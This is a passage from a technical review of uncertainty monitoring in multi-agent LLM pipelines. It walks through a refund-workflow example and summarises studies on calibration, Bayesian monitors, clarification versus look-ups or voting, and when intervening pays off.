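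All four models were overconfident late in their runs. One likely reason is that the easy runs finish early, leaving the harder ones. When Qwen2.5 answered questions, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of the 15 runs that reached the six-step limit. An agent still searching at step six will probably fail, but the agents' stated confidence did not drop enough to reflect this.

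Pooling all the steps hid much of the problem, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Qwen2.5 was underconfident by 16.6 percentage points at step one and overconfident by 32.0 points at step six. When Lin and colleagues fitted a standard correction to the stated probabilities from all the steps together, the overall calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the late overconfidence hardly changed. An operator should therefore check calibration separately for early and late steps, and record whether the model is overconfident or underconfident in each.

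After the same correction, Llama's calibration error fell below 0.001, but its AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance, because the corrected score was essentially constant at the overall success rate.

Lin and colleagues also used ALFWorld to measure how much the steps depended on each other. The simulation includes an expert planner that can calculate how many actions remain from any point, and they counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan. For Qwen3.5, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49.0% chance of reaching step 20 without an error, but the actual figure was 62.2%. Over 50 steps, the product was 13.9% and the actual figure was 27.4%.

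The errors were thus concentrated in fewer runs than independence would predict. Some of this may reflect differences in difficulty, since a hard game can cause several errors without one leading to another. To allow for this, Lin and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same game. The correlation between a step being correct and the run having no earlier errors fell from 0.079 to 0.035, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.067. It rose to 0.395 under a stricter definition, which counted a step as correct only if it made progress. For Llama, the lenient definition gave no clear correlation, but the stricter one gave 0.265. Earlier errors seem to make later ones more likely in these tasks, but the strength of the effect depends heavily on how one defines an error.

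In runs that contained an error, the first one occurred on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5 and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models gave their action at that step an average confidence of about 85%. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but no more than 10% went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps agents spent undoing the damage. Harder games could also explain part of it, because they would produce more errors and more failures.

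This evidence is limited because only the household runs were long, and they used small models. Gemini, the one frontier model, performed only the short task, and its late gap is based on 13 observations.

### Why late steps are hard to learn about

Collecting more runs can help estimate the risk at each step, but the conditional probability of failure at a late step can be learned only from runs that reach that step without an earlier failure.

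Suppose each step fails 5% of the time when no earlier step has failed. Out of 1,000 runs, all provide data on step 1, but only about 377 reach step 20 without a failure and about 81 reach step 50. The standard error of the estimated failure rate is 0.7 percentage points at step 1 and 2.4 points at step 50. To estimate the rate at step 50 as precisely as at step 1, an operator would need more than 12,000 runs.

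This uncertainty is epistemic, since more runs would reduce it, but ordinary operation supplies the data slowly. As agents improve, more runs will reach the later steps cleanly, but failures there will also become rarer. An operator can collect data faster by saving the state of a run partway through and continuing from it many times. Lin and colleagues suggest this for points that few runs reach. The results apply only to the saved states, so the operator has to choose states that resemble those in real use.

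A monitor can also predict success for the whole run directly, which requires only the final outcome of each run and no labels for single steps. This only partly avoids the shortage of data, because few long runs are available to check whether the predictions are still accurate near the end.

### A Bayesian network that watches an insurance workflow

*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) presents a monitor that combines the uncertainty of several steps. The workflow it monitors predicts how many claims insurance customers will make. One agent prepares the data, another builds a predictive model, a third reviews their work and a fourth explains the result.

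The monitor starts with the probabilities that the language model gave to the word fragments in each agent's output. It averages their logarithms:

s = (1/L) Σ log p(zₖ | earlier fragments, input)

Here L is the number of fragments and zₖ is the k-th fragment. Taking the average stops long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The monitor then converts s back to a number between 0 and 1, q = exp(s). For an output with two fragments whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, q is 0.6.

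Custers and Aslansefat use validation runs to fit a calibration function that converts q into an estimated probability that the agent completed its task. They do not use q itself as that probability because fluent text can have a high q and still be wrong.

These estimates go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain event and each arrow shows that one event affects the probability of another. Here, each node represents the success of a task, except the last, which represents the success of the whole workflow and depends on the model, the review of the model and the explanation. The workflow succeeds with probability 0.99 if all three succeed and 0.01 if any of them fails.

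If three independent tasks each have an 80% chance of success, the network would give the workflow a 0.8³ × 0.99 + (1 − 0.8³) × 0.01, or about 51%, chance of success. In an example from Custers and Aslansefat, most steps are at around 80% and the workflow is at 55%. Operators can also use the network to see which step contributes most to the uncertainty. But the network has no loops, so it includes only the final version of any work an agent revises.

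Custers and Aslansefat first varied the temperature.

| Temperature setting | Estimated chance that the workflow succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.2 for all agents | 87.1% |
| 0.2 for data preparation and modelling, 0.7 for review and explanation | 69.0% |
| 0.7 for all agents | 59.2% |
| 1.2 for the explanation agent, 0.7 for the others | 42.8% |

These are the monitor's own estimates, and Custers and Aslansefat do not report how often the workflow actually succeeded at each temperature. A higher temperature makes the model choose less probable words, which lowers q almost by definition. The results therefore show that the monitor responds to randomness, but not that its percentages are accurate.

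In the second test, Custers and Aslansefat introduced errors into the insurance records in 20 ways, for example by removing values or adding noise to the number of claims. They ran the workflow with each of three small models, ten times on the original data and once on each altered dataset. They call the resulting scores uncertainty, but a higher score means more confidence.

| Model | Average score, original data | Average score, altered data | Prediction error, original data | Prediction error, altered data |
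|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7345 | 0.7342 | 0.8856 | 1.0655 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5506 | 0.5573 | 0.8839 | 1.0728 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6012 | 0.5833 | 0.8671 | 1.0157 |

Prediction error rose by 17% to 21%, but the scores barely changed, and the average for Llama 3.1 rose slightly. Severe alterations did not reliably produce low scores either. Heavy noise in the number of claims, the quantity the workflow had to predict, gave a score of 0.6065. The scores listed for the 20 datasets appear to be Qwen's, since they average 0.5833, and 0.6065 is slightly above Qwen's average on the original data.

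This monitor probably detected randomness in sampling better than bad data. That fits how it works, because a model can assign as high a probability to a description of corrupted records as to a description of good ones. The same would be true of agent 3 when it applies the old policy page. But the evidence is weak. The models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are far behind those of late 2026, the samples are small, and the temperature changes may have been a stronger disturbance than many of the changes to the data.

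With Qwen, the workflow detected errors in 90% of the altered datasets, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 and 45% for Llama 2. Llama 2 had the lowest detection rate but the highest confidence scores. The monitor used only the probability of the agents' words and ignored their meaning, so a confidently worded warning could score as well as a confidently worded approval.

A better network could include a node for data quality. Custers and Aslansefat calculated several measures of how far each altered dataset differed from the original, including missing values and shifts in the customer population, but they used these for analysis, not as evidence in the network. For the refund pipeline, the equivalent would be a node for whether the policy page is current, with the page's date as evidence. Custers and Aslansefat say that the network monitors how uncertainty spreads and does not prove that an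 output is correct.

### One set of beliefs for the whole pipeline

Lin and colleagues summarise a proposal in which every component reports a probability distribution. Agent 1 would then pass on both pairs of headphones as options, each with a probability of 50%, and later agents would not treat its guess as a fact.

The original proposal asks for less. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, would leave the language models as they are and keep the probabilities in a separate controller. The controller treats each message from an agent as a noisy observation, much as a navigation system treats a reading from a sensor. Let Y be what the controller wants to know, such as which pair the customer meant, and let rₜ(y) be its belief after t messages. When agent i sends message z, the controller updates its belief by a version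 of Bayes' theorem:

rₜ(y) ∝ rₜ₋₁(y) × pᵢ(z | y)^αᵢ

Here pᵢ(z | y) is the probability that agent i would send message z if y were true. The controller learns this probability from past cases with known outcomes. The weight αᵢ reduces the influence of agents whose messages are unreliable or repeat what others have said.

In the headphones example, the controller starts by giving each pair a 50% probability of being the one the customer meant. Agent 3 then reports that the policy covers the $120 pair. If agent 3 would send that message whichever pair the customer meant, the message is no evidence of which one she meant, and the probability stays at 50%. A monitor that averaged the agents' confidence would have raised its overall confidence because agent 3 was certain.

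Repeated messages are harder to handle. Suppose the controller thinks a refund is 90% likely to be correct, and agent 4 approves 95% of correct refunds and 40% of wrong ones. An approval from agent 4 raises the probability to 95.5%. If a second copy of agent 4 also approves and the controller treats this as independent evidence, the probability rises to 98.1%. Giving the second approval a weight of 0.5 would make it 97.1%. If the copy always agrees with the original, the correct figure is still 95.5%.

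A single weight per agent cannot be right in every case, because two reviewers may err independently on most refunds but both be wrong whenever the policy page is old. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest that the controller could include another unknown variable for the source of shared errors. In the refund pipeline, that variable would be whether the page is current, and the controller would need outside evidence to determine this.

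The design has a clear advantage over Custers and Aslansefat's monitor, because the controller can use the content of a message as well as the probability of its words. For example, a confident warning from a reviewer would lower the estimated chance of success. But the controller's beliefs are only as good as its estimates of how agents behave when they are right and when they are wrong. Those estimates require past cases with known outcomes, and they go out of date when the models or the customers change.

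Papamarkou and colleagues offer examples and design patterns but no tested system. They acknowledge little evidence that ordinary prompting performs worse because it lacks explicit probabilities, especially in short tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. They expect the benefits to grow with longer runs, higher stakes and more tools. A refund pipeline with four agents may need only a small part of the design. If agent 1 passed on both pairs of headphones with their prices and probabilities, agent 3 could detect that the amount was still uncertain before the shop sent any money.

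## Which pipeline failures respond to which remedy

If agent 1 passes both pairs of headphones on, a monitor can detect that the refund amount is uncertain, but it still has to choose whether to ask, search, repeat or stop. The earlier predictions imply that the right choice depends on what caused the uncertainty. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support part of that claim, although few were designed to test it.

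### Asking about an ambiguous request

If the customer can reply in time, the uncertainty about which pair she means is epistemic under the working definition. Asking her should prevent wrong refunds, but a majority vote among repeated runs should not.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and adds six altered versions of each. Each altered version makes the goal, the context or the constraints on permitted actions either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted the unaltered and altered tasks in four harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's input and manage its tool calls. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

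Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, 12.5% when the goal was missing and none when a constraint was missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. This raised the estimated success rate by 24.1 percentage points for missing goals but only 3.2 for missing constraints. The method assumes that users reply completely and agents use the reply well, so real gains would probably be smaller.

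The two gains differ because agents often notice a missing goal but usually don't notice a missing constraint. When a constraint was missing, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs and violated it in every run they completed. The gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked a question in only about 4% of all runs with a missing constraint, if the tasks they asked about were of average difficulty. A shop has the same problem if it never tells its agents to refund only the original card. The rule is easy to supply, but a monitor that waits for signs of uncertainty will not detect that it is missing, so someone has to write it down beforehand.

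The same data allow a rough check on majority voting. Huang and colleagues report each model's average success rate on the altered tasks, the share of tasks it solved at least once in three runs, and the share it solved every time. Together, these figures give the share it solved at least twice, which for all five models is 0.2 to 1.9 points lower than the average success rate. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, succeeded in 24.8% of runs but solved only 23.5% of tasks at least twice. Majority voting would therefore not have helped, except perhaps where the wrong runs disagreed with one another.

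Studies in which agents receive replies also find a benefit. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) used an underspecified version of a software-repair benchmark and reports that interaction with the user improved performance by up to 74% over agents that could not ask.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) compared clarification with repetition for agents operating a desktop computer. In one condition, the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the success criteria explicit. In another, the agent could retry up to five times after learning only that it had failed. In a third, a simulated user also explained how the agent's work differed from what the task required.

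| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Plain retry | Retry with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Adding clarification to a retry helped all three models, as predicted. But Kimi gained more from plain retries than from clearer instructions, so ambiguity alone probably doesn't explain all of its failures. Plain retries also supplied information, because the agent learned from an outside check that it had failed. A refund monitor rarely has such a check before the money is sent. The simulated user also had access to the evaluation results, so it may have given better explanations than a real customer could.

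### Looking up or learning a missing fact

The outdated return policy is also an epistemic problem if the pipeline can reach the current page. A search should correct it, but asking the customer probably will not, since she is unlikely to know when the shop changed its policy.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PROUR, a system that chooses between these two remedies. At each step, PROUR generates five interpretations of what the customer wants and predicts the agent's next action under each. If the predictions differ between interpretations, it asks the customer to clarify. If the next action remains uncertain within each interpretation, it checks the records and policy with read-only tools. Li and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, although PROUR reduces both.

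PROUR was tested on customer-service tasks from τ-bench with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent. The tests also included versions each limited to one remedy, and a version in which a language model chose the remedy without calculating the two uncertainties.

| Version | Retail success (115 tasks) | Airline success (50 tasks) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% |
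| Questions only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| Look-ups only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% |
| Language model chooses | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% |

PROUR had the highest average, as expected if its labels were useful, but the evidence is modest. It led questions alone by about three tasks on the retail set and did slightly worse than look-ups alone on the airline tasks. On τ³-bench, a later version of the benchmark, PROUR averaged 29.0%, compared with 26.3% for look-ups alone and 24.8% for questions alone.

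Li and colleagues classified 19,022 events in τ-bench runs by where the missing information was, and 89.1% concerned facts about the world rather than the customer's wishes. Look-ups alone still did not beat questions alone on average, though they should have if the number of gaps determined success. A likely reason is that one misunderstood preference can make a whole run fail, whereas an agent finds many missing facts during its normal work. Counting uncertain steps is therefore a poor way to decide which remedy would prevent the most failures.

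Language models have also been poor at diagnosing the cause themselves. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 650 cases in which a document was missing, the request was ambiguous, or the problem was too hard for the model. The model had to choose whether to search, ask the user or reason for longer. The best model chose correctly 55% of the time and Llama-3-70B 41%. Always asking the user would have been correct 38% of the time.

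GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous requests but only 19% of the cases where documents were missing. In one example, the user wanted the best yoga class in New York, but the supplied documents covered London. The model might ask whether the user meant London. A refund agent that made this mistake would question the customer about her purchase when it should be checking the date on the policy. Models of late 2026 are much more capable and may diagnose such cases better.

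Retraining is a slower way to supply facts, and a theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2024) limits what retraining can achieve. As Lin and colleagues summarise, a language model calibrated on its training text must make up some facts, at a rate no lower than the share of facts that appeared only once in training. Here, calibration refers to the probabilities a model gives to statements as it generates text, not the confidence it states in its answers.

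Suppose the training text mentions shops' return periods 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of shops that appear only once. The standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention concerns a new shop is then 200/1,000, or 20%. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to statements absent from that text. The text gives no basis for separating the true ones from the false, because one small shop's return period can't be inferred from another's. If plausible falsehoods far outnumber the truths, most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

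More training text lowers this bound if it repeats the facts that appeared only once, but raises it if it mostly adds new shops, each mentioned once. Adding 1,000 such mentions to the example would raise the bound from 20% to 60%. The theorem does not cover the shop's outdated policy, which the training text may have repeated hundreds of times. More copies of the old page would only increase the probability the model assigns to the wrong return period.

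Kirchhof and colleagues cite this result, with related work, as a reason not to expect LLM agents to stop making things up. Lin and colleagues interpret it more narrowly. They limit it to arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts, and point out that retrieving a document or declining to answer can prevent errors that better calibration cannot. The narrower reading suits a pipeline better, because the bound applies to what a model generates from memory, and agent 3 does not need to remember a return period that it can read on a current page.

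### Repeating a run when its result varies

The uncertainty about agent 3's jacket decision is aleatory if no information the monitor could obtain would predict which runs go wrong. In that case, a majority vote should help, but another copy of the policy should not.

Benchmarks measure this variation with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs on a task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that its model succeeded in 81.6% of single runs on retail tasks from τ²-bench, but in all four runs on only 56.1% of tasks. The second figure would be 44% (0.816⁴) if every task had the same success rate, and 81.6% if the model always succeeded or always failed on each task. The actual figure lies between these, so the model regularly failed on some tasks and had varying results on others. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites older results for GPT-4o that show the same pattern. GPT-4o succeeded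 in 61% of single runs and in all eight runs on 25% of tasks, whereas equal success rates would make the second figure 2%.

A majority vote can help only with tasks whose outcome varies between runs. In the desktop experiments, GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of runs and in all three runs on 45.4% of tasks. It must therefore have succeeded at least twice on between 45% and 64% of tasks, so a majority vote over the three runs could have raised success by at most about six points, and might have lowered it.

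Operators can also try to make the model less random. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had three open-weight models always pick the most probable next word, and made the arithmetic independent of other work on the server. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS. Contrary to prediction, it fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Always choosing the most probable word can commit a model to a bad approach that random sampling would sometimes avoid. All three models still solved fewer tasks in all three runs than in a single run, so some variation remained, presumably from the desktop environment.

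Clearer instructions also made results more consistent. With the rewritten instructions, GPT-5 solved 57.6% of tasks in all three runs, up from 45.4%. Some of the seemingly random variation had come from ambiguity, so an operator whose repeated runs disagree should check whether the request was clear before adding a vote across runs.

What the monitor compares between runs matters. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran agents repeatedly on identical inputs and found that they were more consistent in which tools they called, and in what order (average consistency score 0.87), than in the arguments they supplied (0.69). The refund amount is an argument, so a monitor that compared only the sequence of tool calls would miss the difference between a run that paid $40 and one that paid $120.

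A failure predictor can mislead in a similar way. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that a predictor trained on many tasks may learn which tasks are hard rather than which runs of a task are going badly. Such a predictor could help the shop decide which requests to send to a stronger model, but it could not identify the three in ten jacket decisions that are wrong.

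### Querying an unreliable tool again

The pipeline can reduce the uncertainty about the stale order record with a second query or a different source, even though the record looks random to agent 2. Running agent 3 again on the same record should not help, because every run would start from the same mistake.

This prediction has the least experimental support. Lin and colleagues recommend repeated queries, verification and outside sources for unreliable tools, but their experiments do not test a retry. In the earlier calculation, a second query cut double refunds from 4% to 0.16% if stale replies were independent, but did not reduce them if both queries reached the same lagging copy.

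The shop can measure where it falls between these extremes by querying twice about orders it knows it has refunded. Among 5,000 such orders, about 200 first replies (4%) would be stale. If half of the second replies to those 200 were also stale, a second query would only cut double refunds to 2%. The estimate of 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The shop could then try the payment provider's records as the second source, since they should not share the order service's delays.

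### Redesigning how agents work together

If the form that agent 1 fills in has room for only one product, the agent cannot pass on both pairs of headphones even if it notices them. Neither a better model nor a majority vote would add the missing field, so the remedy is to change the form. Engineers who have not found the fault have epistemic uncertainty about it, but the information loss itself is a predictable result of the design, and neither "epistemic" nor "aleatory" describes it well.

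The best-known classification of such faults is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST covers 1,642 trajectories from seven agent frameworks. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: faults in system design, in how agents work together, and in how they verify the result.

These groups show where a failure occurs but not always how to fix it. "Fail to ask for clarification", for instance, belongs to the group on how agents work together, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives its share as 6.8%. If one agent asks the user, there may be no need to change how the agents coordinate. AgentAsk, a narrower scheme that *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) summarises, covers only failures that occur when one agent hands information to another. It distinguishes missing data, references whose meaning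 drifts, corrupted signals and tasks beyond the receiving agent's ability. These distinctions are more useful for choosing a repair, because a missing field and an incapable agent require different changes.

Some coordination failures do not involve missing knowledge about the task. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, running on a 14-billion-parameter model. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of its failures were format errors, in which an agent's output lacked the required form and the system therefore produced no final answer. *MASLab* examined this case because it was an outlier, so the percentage is not typical.

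*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case closer to the refund pipeline. Agents working in sequence reached a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence.

Redesigning a pipeline does not always fix its failures. An early version of the MAST study tried clearer roles and different ways of organising the agents, but according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), these changes were not enough on their own. Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better base models would not fix every failure mode. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes that conclusion and then proposes redundancy and consensus, but neither would add a missing field to agent 1's form.

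Huang and colleagues' experiment shows how much a design change can matter, although it concerns the harness around one agent rather than coordination among several. On the altered tasks, switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1 points. A team that redesigns its pipeline should therefore test the new version with the model it will use, and again whenever it changes models.

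### A direct test of the labels

A label is useful if the best remedy differs between runs with different labels. To test this, the shop could have its monitor label each uncertain run before anyone intervenes. A program would then randomly assign each run a remedy or no remedy, regardless of its label. Staff who knew neither the label nor the remedy would later judge whether each refund was right.

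The refund examples give these predicted failure rates:

| Monitor's label | Ask the customer | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 10% | 50% |
| Decision varies between runs | 30% | 22% |

The first row assumes that customers name the right pair nine times out of ten, and that agent 1 always picks the expensive pair, which is wrong half the time. The second row covers the jacket, where the customer's reply changes nothing. Voting does 40 points worse than asking in the first row and 8 points better in the second, so its result relative to asking differs by 48 points between the rows. If the labels were worthless, we would expect that difference to be zero.

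With 100 runs in each of the four cells, the standard error of that difference would be about 8.5 points, so a small experiment could detect an effect this large. To confirm that a vote works better than a question for the jacket, the shop would need about 420 runs for each remedy, which would give it an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point gap at the 5% significance level. Runs that share a policy page are not independent, so for the outdated policy the shop would have to assign remedies by day and collect data over many days.

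No published experiment appears to have run this test in full, but several have run parts of it. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the randomisation the test requires. Its agents handled retail requests from τ-bench. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, the program randomly chose, with equal probability, whether a stronger model would review it first. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

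For the GPT-5 nano agent, reviewing order cancellations and item changes made success more likely, while the effect of reviewing payment changes was unclear. For the Claude Haiku 5.5 agent, reviewing calls that only read data had almost no effect on average, but reviewing calls that looked up account details helped. Sawarni and colleagues did not correct these results for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance. They also did not record the kind of uncertainty in each call. Labeling it before each random choice, and choosing among several remedies instead of one, would make their design a full test of which failures respond to which remedy.

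Other studies used labels but did not randomise the remedy. In Li and colleagues' comparison, each version of the system followed its own rule throughout, so no ambiguous cases were randomly assigned a look-up instead of a question. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sorted questions by the source of uncertainty and then clarified all of them. Clarification reduced uncertainty most for ambiguous questions and least for gaps in knowledge, as expected from the labels. But even for gaps in knowledge, where clarification is supposedly the wrong remedy, it reduced uncertainty by 21% to 52% in five of the tests. The study also measured the model's uncertainty rather than its errors, and a model can become more certain of a wrong answer.

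For most of their datasets, Liu and colleagues labeled a request ambiguous only if the model failed on it and then succeeded after clarification. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it guarantees that clarification works on the "ambiguous" cases. A fair test has to assign the labels before anyone knows which remedy works.

### Intervention advantage

Even a correct label does not settle whether the monitor should act. That depends on the intervention advantage, the expected utility of intervening minus the expected utility of continuing:

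A_i(h) = E[U | do(i), h] − E[U | continue, h]

Here h is the record of the run so far, i is the intervention, and U is the value of the final result after all costs. Writing do(i) means the monitor carries out the intervention, which is different from observing past runs in which somebody happened to intervene.

Suppose agent 3 has a 20% chance of being wrong about a refund. The agent first enters a draft, which the shop can cancel. An overnight check finds every wrong draft, and cancelling one costs $3. The next step is a bank transfer, which the shop cannot recall, and a wrong transfer costs $100. A staff review costs $10 and is always right.

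| When the monitor decides | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of a review | Advantage of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draft | $0.60 | $10 | −$9.40 |
| Before the bank transfer | $20 | $10 | +$10 |
| After the bank transfer | $20 | $30 | −$10 |

The risk of failure is 20% in every row, but a review is worthwhile only in the second. A monitor that triggered a review whenever the risk exceeded 10% would waste money on reviews in the first and third.

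The label helps the monitor estimate the advantage of each remedy. In the earlier example, the $2 question has a positive advantage when the request is ambiguous and a negative one when agent 3's judgement is erratic.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured these advantages in simulated household tasks. They replayed each run to a chosen point and tried every option from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, so a high score did not distinguish runs an expert could rescue from those already lost. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the resulting decisions.

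Changing what the monitor learned to predict worked much better. Zhang and colleagues trained two monitors with the same inputs and the same kind of model, one to predict failure and the other to predict the utility of handing over to an expert. With a perfect expert, the average loss compared with the best available action was 0.513 for the monitor that predicted failure and 0.094 for the one that predicted utility, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1.

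In a follow-up test on 300 new tasks, monitors could hand a run over to GPT-5.4. The monitor that used failure risk handed over 48% of its runs, and 37% of its runs succeeded. A monitor trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of its runs, and 45% of its runs succeeded. The agents were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a stronger agent might gain less from a handover. The choice of monitor made little difference on mathematics and question-answering tasks, where the only help available was having the same model check its own work.

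Intervening can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. If a share f of runs would fail, and an intervention rescues a share r of those but spoils a share d of the others, the success rate changes by

f r − (1 − f) d

Suppose intervening rescues 30% of the runs that would otherwise fail (r = 0.3) and breaks 10% of those that would otherwise succeed (d = 0.1). Intervening in every run then lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points if 20% of runs would otherwise fail, but raises it by 14 points if 60% would. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) recommends measuring r and d in a small pilot before deployment. In its experiments, even an ideal critic that interrupted runs raised the success rate by only about 1 to 3 points.

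The shop can use the following table to choose which remedy to try in such a pilot.

| Failure | Evidence for its class | Useful data | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Epistemic if the customer can reply. Clarification improved retries for all three models that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested. | The customer's reply | Ask before paying |
| Rule that nobody stated | Epistemic, but agents rarely notice the gap. Huang and colleagues estimated that their questions would add only 3.2 points. | A written list of rules | State the rules beforehand and block forbidden actions |
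| Missing or outdated fact | Epistemic if a current source is within reach. Mixed results: look-ups alone helped on the airline tasks that Li and colleagues used, but not on the retail tasks. | The current page and its date | Look the fact up; retrain only if new text will repeat it |
| Decision that varies between runs | Partly aleatory, partly hidden ambiguity. Less random decoding helped two models and harmed a third. | Repeated runs with known outcomes | Check the request, then vote if the agent is usually right |
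| Unreliable tool | Reducible if a second reply is at least partly independent. Recommended by Lin and colleagues, who did not test a retry. | Pairs of replies to the same query | Query again or use another source |
| Fault in coordination | Neither label fits well. Indirect evidence: one change of harness moved success by more than 8 points, in opposite directions for two models. | Records of what each agent passed on | Redesign the handoff and retest with the same model |

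## Failures that the collected data do not represent

The remedies compared so far are for failures that somebody at the shop has already noticed. A pipeline can also fail in ways that its records do not contain. This can happen because nobody thought of the failure, because the pipeline has changed since the shop collected the records, or because a dishonest customer has worked out how the monitor decides. Another thousand runs like those already recorded would help little with any of these failures.

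### Failure modes that nobody listed

Drouin and colleagues divide completeness uncertainty, which concerns whatever a probabilistic risk assessment leaves out, into known and unknown omissions. Analysts may knowingly leave out earthquakes, or accidents while a reactor is shut down, because they have no suitable model or expect these events to add little to the total risk. Unknown omissions are failure modes that nobody has recognised.

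When an omission is known, a plant's operator can extend the PRA, narrow the proposed change so that the omission does not affect it, or show that the omission is too small to matter, which is called screening. Some omissions can be screened without calculation, such as avalanches at a plant in the middle of a desert. Otherwise, analysts compare the omitted item with a numerical limit. They may drop an initiating event if it is expected less than once in a million reactor-years, its frequency is below a tenth of the core-damage frequency from internal events, and core damage would still require two separate trains of safety equipment to fail. The accident sequences they drop should together make up less than 5% of the core-damage frequency for that hazard. This limit prevents an analyst from dropping a large risk by splitting it into pieces that each look negligible.

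In a bounding analysis, an analyst assumes the worst credible outcome and checks whether the risk is still acceptable. For example, the analyst might assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nobody puts it out.

Neither method works for failure modes that nobody has recognised. For those, Drouin and colleagues rely on defence in depth, safety margins, and a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

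Numerical screening is hard to apply to an agent pipeline. By the rule of three, the shop would need about three million clean runs to rule out a one-in-a-million failure, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout. It is easier to screen out failures that are impossible, such as an agent mistakenly changing a customer's bank details when it has no permission to change them. The limit on the total is also worth copying, because fifty failure modes that each affect 0.1% of refunds could together affect 5%.

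Capping losses works well for money because the shop can set the caps itself. It can program the payment service to refuse any refund above $150 and to stop issuing refunds after $2,000 in a day. These caps hold whatever goes wrong among the agents, as long as the payment service enforces them independently. They do not limit other harms, such as revealing one customer's address to another.

Monitoring has to include random checks of approved refunds, since an unforeseen failure may trigger no alarm. If staff check a random share a of refunds and recognise every error they see, the expected number of wrong refunds up to and including the first one they find is 1/a, which is 50 if they check 2% of refunds and 10 if they check 10%. The failure rate does not affect this number, because a rarer failure takes longer to find but also produces wrong refunds more slowly. With the $150 cap, the expected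 loss by the time they find it is at most $7,500 when checking 2% and $1,500 when checking 10%. But staff who relied on the same outdated policy page as the agents would not recognise the error.

The shop can also estimate how incomplete its list of failure causes is. Suppose staff have sorted 50 past failures by cause, and 8 of the causes occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure has a new cause is then 8/50, or 16%. The estimate covers only failures that staff can detect, and it applies only while conditions stay similar.

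During a run, a monitor can flag requests that look unlike past ones and send them to a person. This filter is rough because many unusual requests are easy to handle, and an unforeseen failure can begin with an ordinary request.

### A framework for a heart-scan system

Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, propose a more elaborate scheme for a system in which LLM agents help doctors interpret echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). They separate epistemological uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge, from ontological uncertainty, which they consider a property of the system or its surroundings. Ontological uncertainty includes noise in the ultrasound signal, changes in the system's structure while it runs, and how doctors and agents react to one another.

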